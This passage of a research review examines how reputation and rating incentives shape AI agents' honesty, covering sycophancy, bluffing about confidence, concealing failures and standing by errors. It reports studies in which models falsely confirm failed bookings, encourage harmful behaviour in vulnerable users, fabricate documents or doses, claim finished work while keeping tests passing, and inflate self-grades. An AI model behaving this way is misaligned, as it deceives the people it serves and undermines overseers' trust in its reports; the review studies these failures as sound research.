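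In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually discover that an answer was wrong, but not when they never find out, because they remain satisfied.

User feedback had worse effects in an earlier experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to make a booking for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk users out of the trip or to carry on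 as if there had been no error.

The false confirmation is impression management rather than sycophancy, but the same kind of feedback can produce both. The deception worked only because users gave their ratings before they could find out the confirmation was false. A marketplace that collected ratings after the departure date would give an agent much less reason to lie.

Williams and colleagues also had the model talk to users about personal problems, such as the temptation to take drugs. They made only 2% of these users reward it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It could identify the first group because their descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The users it harmed were pleased with it, so its average rating would not have revealed the problem.

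The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model was small and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behavior, but not how often it does in practice.

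### Protecting the user's face

A model can also please people who haven't stated an opinion. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Goffman's concept of face to define "social sycophancy" as excessive protection of the user's self-image. It compares 11 models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with human replies.

| Type of reply | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
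| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

For example, a 32-year-old mother asked how to be more confident when making friends. A person suggested she join a mothers' group, while a DeepSeek model began by telling her that her feelings were completely normal.

That reply may be wordy, but it does her no obvious harm. *FIGS* (2026), which describes a competing test, criticizes ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy. In one of its experiments, replies written to get the lowest possible scores passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check for appropriate validation. If a reply is sycophantic only when it sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests, the figures in the table overstate sycophancy.

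Another part of ELEPHANT avoids most of this problem. Cheng and colleagues collected 1,591 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones in which readers sided with the writer. GPT-4o then retold each story from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for a version of GPT-4o from before the withdrawn update, and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Siding with both parties may sometimes be excusable, since the retold stories could leave out damaging details. But the large differences between models given the same stories suggest that the models themselves cause much of the problem.

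### What models do before anyone rates them

Any sycophancy that models show before RLHF must have a source other than ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. They followed the models from base versions, which have only learned to predict text, through fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences to the released versions.

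They measured both whether a wrong suggestion changed a model's answer and how far it shifted the model's probabilities. Counting only changed answers can make a confident model look more independent than it is. A suggestion that shifts the odds by a factor of seven will overturn an answer the model favors by three to one but not one it favors by twenty to one, even though the suggestion had the same influence both times.

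Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's, as expected from learning to predict human text, where experts are more often right. But base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the later versions gave in more often than their base models. The pressure was greater when the user named a wrong answer in reply. The later versions then adopted that answer in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

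Preference training did not always make models more sycophantic. In the Tülu-3 family, the version fine-tuned on example answers gave in most readily, and preference training reduced sycophancy. In the OLMo-2 family, sycophancy increased at every stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples uses no ratings, though the examples may reflect someone's idea of how a pleasing assistant behaves. The main results come from multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

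These results are compatible with the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, in which training strengthens a tendency the model already has. But they show that RLHF isn't the only source of sycophancy.

Knowing about the user can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Wrongful agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. This happened without any further training. An agent that keeps notes on its regular clients would have similar information.

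Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, question whether sycophancy is approval-seeking. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They compared the model's internal activity in each role with its activity under neutral instructions, using the same 948 situations. The neutral activity was closest to the conflict-avoiding character's 84.7% of the time and to the approval-seeking character's only 6.8% of the time. However, the text the model wrote under neutral instructions was most often closest to the approval-seeking character's.

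The neutral state was closest to conflict avoidance, but it formed a group of its own, separate from all three characters, so this closeness doesn't mean the model was avoiding conflict. A cautious character might just resemble an ordinary assistant. Jain and colleagues suspect that RLHF produced this default, but they tested only one model and did not compare it with its base version.

Avoiding conflict could also help an agent protect its standing. If an agent has an average of 4.9 stars, a one-star rating lowers the average 39 times as much as a five-star rating raises it. The agent therefore has more reason to avoid annoying clients than to delight them, so we cannot use the distinction to determine whether sycophancy is a defense of standing.

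### Leaderboards and the developer's reputation

Models gain a public reputation when people compare them on leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, which LMArena ran and now calls Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) say in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard has enormous influence over the media, the AI industry and academic research, and that benchmarks like it affect funding decisions. The reputation at stake is mainly the developer's, so a company can have a strong reason to please voters even if its model has none.

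Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To test the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the gain from picking the luckiest score follows from simple statistics.

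LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. New votes do correct a score inflated by luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a style that voters prefer. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. It gave longer, more engaging answers than the public version, which lacked its emojis and expressive manner. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

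Pleasing voters can mean giving better answers, and long answers with emojis aren't necessarily sycophantic. LMArena told critics that if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported. A training experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

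The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) restricts the leaderboard to publicly available models. A developer that tests a model before release must confirm that the public version will be identical, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* provides for removing the model if the two differ. These rules prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. But LMArena also said that every developer may test several versions before release, so companies can still choose the one preferred by the same voters who favored agreeable answers to unjustified moral claims.

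## Impression management: overstated confidence and hidden failures

An agent can also win approval by making its own work look better than it is. On every job, the coding agent can overstate its chance of success before it starts, and afterward it can leave out whatever went wrong. Concern for reputation gives it a reason not to overstate its chances, because the job may fail in front of the client and damage future trust. But the same concern gives it a reason to hide failures, since doing so protects that trust as long as nobody finds them.

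### Overstating the odds of success

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model the false promise as a game between an AI agent and a client. In each of two rounds, the client has a task, and the agent reports how confident it is of completing it. The client then either pays the agent a fee to attempt the task or does it alone, which always succeeds but takes effort. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails.

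Converted to dollars, a finished task in the experiments is worth $100 to the client, doing it alone takes $50 of effort, and delegating it carries a $10 fee. Working alone leaves the client with $50, so delegating is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. Only the agent knows which, and it must report one of those two numbers.

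The client is unsure about the agent's honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports the true number, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, while a less able one finds only 20% easy. The client sees how well the agent performs only after delegating.

Suppose the client starts out 50% sure of each quality and expects every strategic agent to claim 85% whatever the task. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs after the first round:

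| First round | Chance the agent is honest | Chance it is able | Will the client trust its next claim of 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 85% and succeeds | 46% | 75% | Yes |
| Claims 85% and fails | 13% | 36% | No |
| Reports 15%, and the client does the task | 100% | 20% | Yes |

A strategic agent with a hard task can tell the truth, earning nothing now and $10 in the next round. If it bluffs, it earns $10 now and has a 15% chance of succeeding and earning another $10. Its expected total is $11.50, so bluffing pays more. But if the second round represents a longer stretch of work worth $30, telling the truth earns $30, while bluffing earns an expected $14.50. The two options pay the same when later work is worth about $11.76.

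Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium of their game, however much an agent cares about the future. Suppose every strategic agent told the truth and clients knew it. Every claim of 85% would then come from an easy task, and 15% of easy tasks fail by chance. Clients would therefore attribute a failure to chance, so an agent with a hard task could claim 85%, take the $10 and lose no trust.

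When later work is worth more than $11.76, the agent therefore bluffs some of the time. With the client in the table, it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks in equilibrium. Admitting that a task is hard lowers the client's estimate of the agent's ability to 20%. The client rehires a candid agent anyway as long as candor is good evidence of honesty, but that evidence weakens as more strategic agents tell the truth. When strategic agents bluff on 65% of hard tasks, the client is only just willing to rehire a candid agent. If later work is worth even more, the client's rate of rehiring changes, but the agent bluffs just as often.

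A better reputation can lead to more bluffing. If the client starts out 90% sure of both qualities, it is still about 75% sure that the agent is honest after a broken promise, and the agent's next claim will persuade it. A strategic agent with a reputation this secure bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future work.

In a two-round game, however, the client has little chance to compare an agent's claims with its results. An able agent that always claimed an 85% chance of success would succeed only 71% of the time, and a client could notice the difference over a hundred jobs. Marketplaces that record agents' claims as well as their results would make this easier.

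### Understating ability to avoid a test

The same incentives can make an agent hide what it can do. Agents fail even easy tasks 15% of the time, and the client learns nothing about an agent it turns away. Suppose later work is worth $100. A strategic agent that reports its 85% chance of success on an easy task expects $10 now and $85 later, or $95 in total. If it pretends the task is hard, the client turns it away and it keeps the whole $100.

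Understatement can't last in equilibrium while clients hire only confident agents. An agent cautious enough to understate its confidence would also admit when tasks were hard, so claims of 85% would come only from easy tasks. Failures would then look like bad luck again, and the agent would have no reason to fear them. Arghal and colleagues find that understatement survives only when clients interpret reports in reverse, preferring agents that sound unsure. Strategic agents then sound unsure about easy tasks to get hired, and sometimes sound sure about hard ones to avoid being hired. This equilibrium requires clients to believe that most agents are dishonest.

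In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), the most trusted experts tend to be more cautious. Clients act more fully on a well-regarded expert's advice, so its failures are easier to see. If those failures also damage its reputation more than successes improve it, the expert recommends a risky project only when success is very likely. In the Confidence Game, however, a strong reputation can withstand a failure, so the agent is free to take risks. Which case applies to an AI agent depends on whether its clients treat one failure after a long good record as bad luck or as evidence of its true ability.

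### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play the agent in the first round. They told it the true chance of success, so it could not overstate its confidence by mistake. They varied the client's starting beliefs and the value of the later fee, and collected 3,999 usable reports. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones.

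The instructions told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its report need not be true, and that it should maximize its fees. The experiment therefore tests how a model calculates when honesty has no value of its own, and does not show that models bluff unprompted. The bluffing rate also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The 56% comes from the prompt that drew the least bluffing, while another produced 86%.

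The table compares the model with the theory, averaged over starting beliefs. A reputation is secure here if it survives a failure and fragile if it does not.

| Value of the later fee relative to today's | 19 times | 3 times | 1.2 times | half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing with a secure reputation, measured | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Bluffing with a secure reputation, predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
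| Bluffing with a fragile reputation, measured | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Bluffing with a fragile reputation, predicted | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

With a fragile reputation, the model bluffed about as often as predicted until the later fee lost most of its value. But it behaved almost the same way when its reputation was secure. The payments it wrote down as its expectations help explain why. When the client was certain to pay in the second round, the model expected only 44% of the fee on average. It also estimated a 68% chance that the client would accept a confident report in cases where acceptance was certain. Its choices made sense given these estimates, since when its own figures favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

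The model therefore underestimated how secure its reputation was, and this made it more honest, which complicates the idea that anxiety about standing leads to defensive behavior. Before a task, admitting doubt is the cautious way to protect a reputation, because a bluff may fail in public. But the same misjudgment could lead a model to conceal a failure that nobody else has seen, because saying nothing is then the cautious choice.

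There is also little reason to think the model was attached to its reputation. Updating beliefs about honesty and ability at the same time is difficult, so it may have used a rough rule such as "failures reduce trust". Training may also have made it somewhat reluctant to lie, and the pessimistic estimates may have been a way to justify the choice.

Arghal and colleagues used the model's reporting pattern to calculate how much a client would lose from this bluffing. A client that took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what it could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A client that knew how the model reports would recover less than a third of that loss. The rest can't be recovered because a confident report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones. If every agent is strategic, a trusting client is better off working alone unless more than 64% of agents are able.

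The model also answered real mathematics questions, each asked both plainly and inside the game. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when asked plainly and by 19 points in the game. Only about a third of the increase in this gap came from higher confidence, and the rest came from an unexplained fall in accuracy. Confidence also became less informative, which is the clearer problem. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

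Overstated confidence need not be strategic. In *MarketBench* (2026), models predicted whether they would solve each of 93 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview greatly overestimated its chances, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini underestimated theirs. An incentive to win work would push all three models' estimates upward, so errors in both directions look more like poor self-knowledge than strategy. Showing a model its results on other tasks made its predictions more useful, so a track record can improve honesty without threatening any model's standing.

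### Concealing a failure afterward

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, counting only agents that explicitly announce when they have finished. On another benchmark, AI raters were poor at catching such reports. Given one false report of success and one true one, the best rater would pick out the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the raters on a marketplace do no better, a false report of success is likely to earn the same score as a true one.

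In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The term "upward deception" comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers. In the simplest tasks, an agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but every tool for opening the file returned an error. In other tasks, the agent could not read the right file but found a similar one beside it, or had to download a document that did not exist. No instruction encouraged lying. The table shows how often agents failed to disclose the problem.

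| Obstacle | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools broken | 27.5% | 62.5% | 97.5% |
| File lacks the information | 55% | 76% | 90% |
| Similar file used in place of an unreadable one | 2.5% | 54% | 90% |
| No tool for downloading | 30% | 72% | 97.5% |
| Document does not exist | 0% | 61% | 82.5% |

When tools were broken, GPT-4.1 hid the failure least often and Kimi K2 most often. When a requested document did not exist, agents invented one and saved it under the requested name, without disclosing that it was synthetic, in 45% of cases on average. GPT-5 never did this in those tasks, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it against this kind of deception, but it left out the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with broken tools. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own.

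In some cases the agent had clear evidence of the problem. One agent searched for the dose of a medicine, and its own log recorded "Dose found: None". It then chose a specific dose and gave a plausible explanation for it. This is harder to explain as a failure to notice the error.

The agents had no reputation at stake in any of these tasks, since nobody rated them and no later work depended on their answers. The results therefore show that the agents concealed failures, but not why. Guo and colleagues conjecture that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents may treat an error message as a small obstacle because they have no guidance on how to handle it.

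Some failures went undisclosed because of how Guo and colleagues designed the tasks. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room for an explanation. When they tested three of the most deceptive models without this requirement, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same models not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but the rate was still 25–50%.

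Agents may also miss failures that nobody points out. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values, such as an account balance, in invented company databases. The tool never returned a usable value, but it only sometimes reported an error. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value as fact or gave a false reason for not answering. None of the answers was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45% were when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. Across all types of failure, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. This fell to 0.9% when an added sentence required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded.

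A strong urge to look competent should not disappear so easily. These results suggest that many false reports come from a missing step, which a platform could add to every job by requiring a field for failed checks. But Guo and colleagues' agents received error messages and often didn't report them. One likely reason is that they could still produce a plausible answer, which gave them more opportunity to conceal how they got it. They could search the web, open another file or rely on general knowledge about medicine or law, while Gemini could not know the balance of an invented account.

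### The pursuit of apparent success

An older experiment supports the idea that training rewards the appearance of success. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check their answers. People approved of the answers more often after training, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming. The programs became harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. Although the researchers had not set out to train deception, the models learned to make their errors more convincing because the people rewarding them could not reliably detect mistakes.

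Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes similar behavior in longer jobs. A researcher there who had worked extensively with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 found that on large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and claimed to have finished. In one case, a model ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, even though the script had returned errors. In another, a model that was supposed to convert a program to a new design wrote new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described the result as an "additive approach".

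Redwood Research calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a fairly general tendency to make a task look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. It suspects the main cause is training on tasks whose graders can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good. On this account, much of the behavior probably comes from a collection of habits, and the models need not be consciously trying to deceive.

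When the researcher asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Asking also revealed that the computers were set up incorrectly. This counts against a strong drive to protect an image, because an agent determined to defend its standing should be most evasive when asked directly about a failure. The pattern looks more like a habit of writing favorable reports, which gives some hope for training models to confess without being asked. The models were less candid with AI reviewers, though. They made up excuses, such as a shortage of time when there was no deadline, and their write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers. A marketplace that relies on AI raters would have more reason to worry about this than one where clients ask their own questions.

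This evidence comes mainly from one person's experience with unusually difficult, autonomous projects. Redwood Research acknowledged that it is often hard to tell misleading behavior from lack of ability. It gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but was less optimistic about work that even experts find hard to judge.

### Changing what a rating is worth

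An experimenter could test whether concern for standing causes concealment by giving an agent a failure that only it knows about and varying how much work depends on its rating. No published experiment appears to do exactly this, but several vary the stakes and measure a related kind of honesty.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues with AI merchants. The threat to a merchant's rating did little by itself to reduce fabrication. Merchants that received a placebo note fabricated at almost the same rate whether or not complaints lowered their rating. Fabrication fell when merchants were reminded to reconsider what had lowered their rating. When they kept a lasting memory of that lesson, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory,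 merchants resumed lying once their ratings recovered.

The merchants could see their ratings fall, but they did not connect the fall to their own false claims. Even when the connection was explained to them in every round, about half of the features they added were false. Agents may need to work out that honesty protects their standing before a reputation system can make them honest. They may likewise need to work out that a dishonest tactic protects their standing before the system can lead them to use it. Some models can plan ahead about a rating. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), the AI sellers all intended to cheat when their market was about to end. Erlei and Meub raised the stakes of cheating by giving GPT-5.1 experts recognizable labels, with mixed effects.

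In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) varied whether models' grades of their own work affected their training reward. Two small models completed tasks and graded their work from 0 to 1. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in the other an outside measure set the reward and the grade had no effect. On summaries of news articles, the models' grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. The outside measure counts words shared with a reference summary and can give low marks to good summaries, so the difference between the two gaps is more informative than either gap alone. On judging whether film reviews were positive, where the right answer is clear, grades were about 0.20 too high when they set the reward and were not inflated when they did not.

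Tying reward to a model's self-assessment can therefore teach it to inflate that assessment, especially when quality is hard to measure. But the overconfidence that remained on summaries did not come from the reward. An agent that praises its own poor work on a marketplace may have learned to do so because of the rating, or it may be overconfident for other reasons. Removing the rating would fix only the first problem.

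Raising the stakes for an AI model can also make its judges more lenient. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three AI judges decide whether the same 1,520 answers were safe, sometimes adding a sentence about how the scores would affect the model that wrote the answers. Judges generally became more lenient when told that low scores would lead to retraining or shutdown, and also when told that high scores would lead to release. In the largest shift, one judge went from flagging 33% of subtly harmful answers to flagging 23%. Only one judge produced written reasoning, and that reasoning never mentioned the consequences. An experiment on honest reporting would therefore have to hide the stakes from its AI judges, because more lenient judges could make agents look more honest than they are.

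## Face-saving: standing by errors, attacking critics and resisting replacement

Once the client discovers the missing records and complains, the coding agent can no longer hide the bug. It can admit the mistake, insist that the code is right, or attack whoever ran the check. Concern for reputation can make it rational to deny the bug even if the client has evidence of it.

### Why it costs something to change your mind

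Suppose a website keeps crashing, and the cause is equally likely to be the database or the network. On Monday an agent examines the site and names a cause. A talented agent's first diagnosis is right 90% of the time and an ordinary agent's 60%. The client thinks this agent is equally likely to be talented or ordinary. On Tuesday the agent runs another test, which points to the true cause 75% of the time. The client sees the agent's diagnoses but not the test.

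If the test contradicts Monday's diagnosis, a talented agent should stand by its answer, because its first reading was more reliable than the test. An ordinary agent should change its answer, since the first one now has only a one-in-three chance of being right. Clients who expect this will conclude that any agent that changes its answer is ordinary and that one that keeps its answer has a 65% chance of being talented.

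An ordinary agent that cares enough about future jobs will therefore stick to Monday's answer. Clients who realize this will stop being impressed by consistency, but the agent will still stick to its answer because changing it would reveal that it is ordinary. Its final diagnosis is then right 60% of the time instead of 75%. Finding out the true cause later doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that stuck to a wrong answer still has a 20% chance of being talented but unlucky, while one that corrected itself is certainly ordinary.

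Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, found this reluctance in a model of a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. They also found the opposite fault at the start, when the manager exaggerates his own information. A second example shows why. Agents estimate how long a project will take, starting from 100 hours, give or take 10. They take one measurement a week, with a typical error of 5 hours for a fast learner and 10 for a slow one. If both kinds use their evidence correctly, they revise their estimates by these typical amounts:

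| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 8.9 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Slow learner | 7.1 hours | 4.1 hours |

A fast learner adjusts more at first because its evidence is better, and less later because it has less left to learn. A slow learner trying to pass for a fast one will therefore adjust too much after its first measurement and too little after its second.

The result comes purely from what decisions reveal about competence, and doesn't require clients to punish failure more than they reward success. Prendergast and Stole connect it to psychological research on cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. The two explanations predict different behavior when nobody is watching. A manager who persists to protect a reputation should then change course, while one who has come to believe in the project will carry on. Halac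 and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, note that concern for reputation can make a manager slow to quit a project if quitting means admitting that it has failed.

Observers sometimes reward standing by errors. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 US adults, Umphres (2020) found that people who put more into something they had already invested in came across as more competent, warm and confident. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment. If raters of AI agents react the same way, training or selection could favor agents that stand by their mistakes, even if no agent understands why this improves its ratings. But clients who have just complained will often prefer an agent that gives in, so their ratings would favor the opposite behavior.

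### What would count as face-saving in a language model

Another reason a language model might repeat itself is that it writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation, and speakers in human text usually keep the positions they take. A model may also keep its answer because the evidence supports it. Attributing the work to somebody else, as in the earlier test, helps separate these explanations, especially if the experimenter also gives the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model.

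| Why the agent keeps its answer | What a fresh copy does | What the agent does if the answer is another's |
|---|---|---|
| Justified confidence | Gives the same answer | Still defends it |
| Consistency with earlier text | May answer differently | Still defends it |
| Face-saving | May answer differently | Drops it more readily |

Even the last result would not be conclusive, because a model could have learned to be consistent only with text marked as its own. It would also help to vary whether anyone will read or rate the reply, since an agent that protects its image should be more stubborn when someone will.

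### Do models stand by their answers?

Most experiments test only whether a model keeps its answer when a user objects. Models often give in, even when their answer was correct. A model that always gives in will accept bad corrections as well as good ones, while a model that never gives in may be either well informed or impossible to correct.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested how seven models respond to objections when they are right and when they are wrong. They asked each model every question four times and kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer every time. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. The wording was the same in both cases and never included an argument, though some users claimed expertise or named a textbook.

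When the user was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro gave up their correct answers at most 25% of the time. Three Ministral models did so 53% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 55% to 97% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so at least 96% of the time. When the user was right, every model except the two GPT-6 models accepted the correction at least 79% of the time.

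Basta and colleagues combine the two rates by converting each to a position on a normal curve and subtracting the position for wrong users from the position for right ones. An agent that yields to 80% of users who are right and 20% of users who are wrong scores 1.68. An agent that yields to 95% and 80% of them, respectively, scores only 0.80, although it accepts more valid corrections. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama gave in so often that its score means little.

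Most of these models therefore have the opposite problem to face-saving. The GPT-6 models did refuse more than a fifth of valid corrections under some kinds of pressure, but misplaced confidence explains these refusals as well as stubbornness does. Each model had given the same wrong answer four times, and the user offered no reason to change it.

The models' accounts of why they gave in are closer to face-saving. Basta and colleagues asked each model whether the user's message had changed its answer. After dropping a correct answer solely because the user disputed it, Ministral 8B denied being influenced 30.5% of the time and Ministral 14B 16.4%, compared with 9% or less for the others. An agent that says it found the mistake by itself looks more independent than one that gave way. This evidence is weak because human coders often disagreed about how to classify the explanations, and some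 models misunderstood the question.

Telling models to stand firm can make them reject valid corrections too. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a verifiable fact supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but the rate at which it accepted valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. A developer who trained away sycophancy in this way could produce an agent that looks as if it can't admit a mistake.

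A model that gives in on an answer may still refuse to take an unauthorized action. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only for verified users. Llama, which abandoned almost every correct answer, never made or claimed to have made an unauthorized change in 960 conversations.

### Apologies and what follows them

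An apology can honestly restore an agent's image only if the agent then behaves better. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two copies of the same model tried to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got none and its partner got 10.

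The researchers told the agents what had supposedly happened in the last round. Each agent decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages, they chose their next moves. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after one of them had exploited the other and apologized.

| Model | Apologizing agent cooperated | Partner cooperated |
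|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it had exploited its partner and did not apologize, so its apologies carried some information. But after both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it apologized (49%) than if it didn't (94%). When Mistral chose "repair trust" as its reason after exploiting its partner, both agents defected in about half of the next rounds.

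These comparisons don't show that apologizing changed what an agent did, since the agents chose when to apologize. They are also weak evidence of face-saving. Mistral apologized almost every time its partner had exploited it, even though it had nothing to be sorry for, and then cooperated only about 20% of the time. That looks more like a habit of polite phrasing than an attempt to cover up a fault. None of the agents had really defected, and no later partner would see their records.

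In a second experiment, agents could back their apologies by taking on some of their partner's penalty points. After one agent had exploited the other, mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini offered this compensation, but not when Claude and Mistral did. A marketplace operator would therefore have to check an agent's later work to tell whether its behavior had improved, even if it had taken on penalty points when it apologized.

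### Retaliation on eBay

An agent can also protect its image by deterring critics with the threat of retaliation. Until 2007, eBay's buyers and sellers could rate each other, and each rating appeared immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 transactions from seven countries and found strong signs of retaliation. When both sides left bad feedback, the seller left theirs second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who left negative ratings typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive.

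Sellers had several reasons to retaliate. Some were probably just angry. Retaliation might also discourage future buyers from complaining, since they could see how a seller had treated earlier critics. And because eBay would remove ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them, a seller who had left a negative rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

Retaliation made up less than 1.2% of cases in which both sides left feedback, but the threat of it affected many more transactions. Unhappy buyers stayed silent or waited for the seller to rate them first. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, far more than the ratings suggested. Reciprocity also had a benefit, because when sellers promised to return a good rating, more of their satisfied buyers left one.

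Bolton and colleagues compared two possible remedies in laboratory auctions: hiding ratings until both sides had submitted theirs, and letting buyers add detailed ratings that sellers could not answer. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the original system and about an 80% chance under either remedy, so a good score became better evidence of good work. Trading efficiency also rose by 27% with detailed ratings and 16% with hidden ones, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

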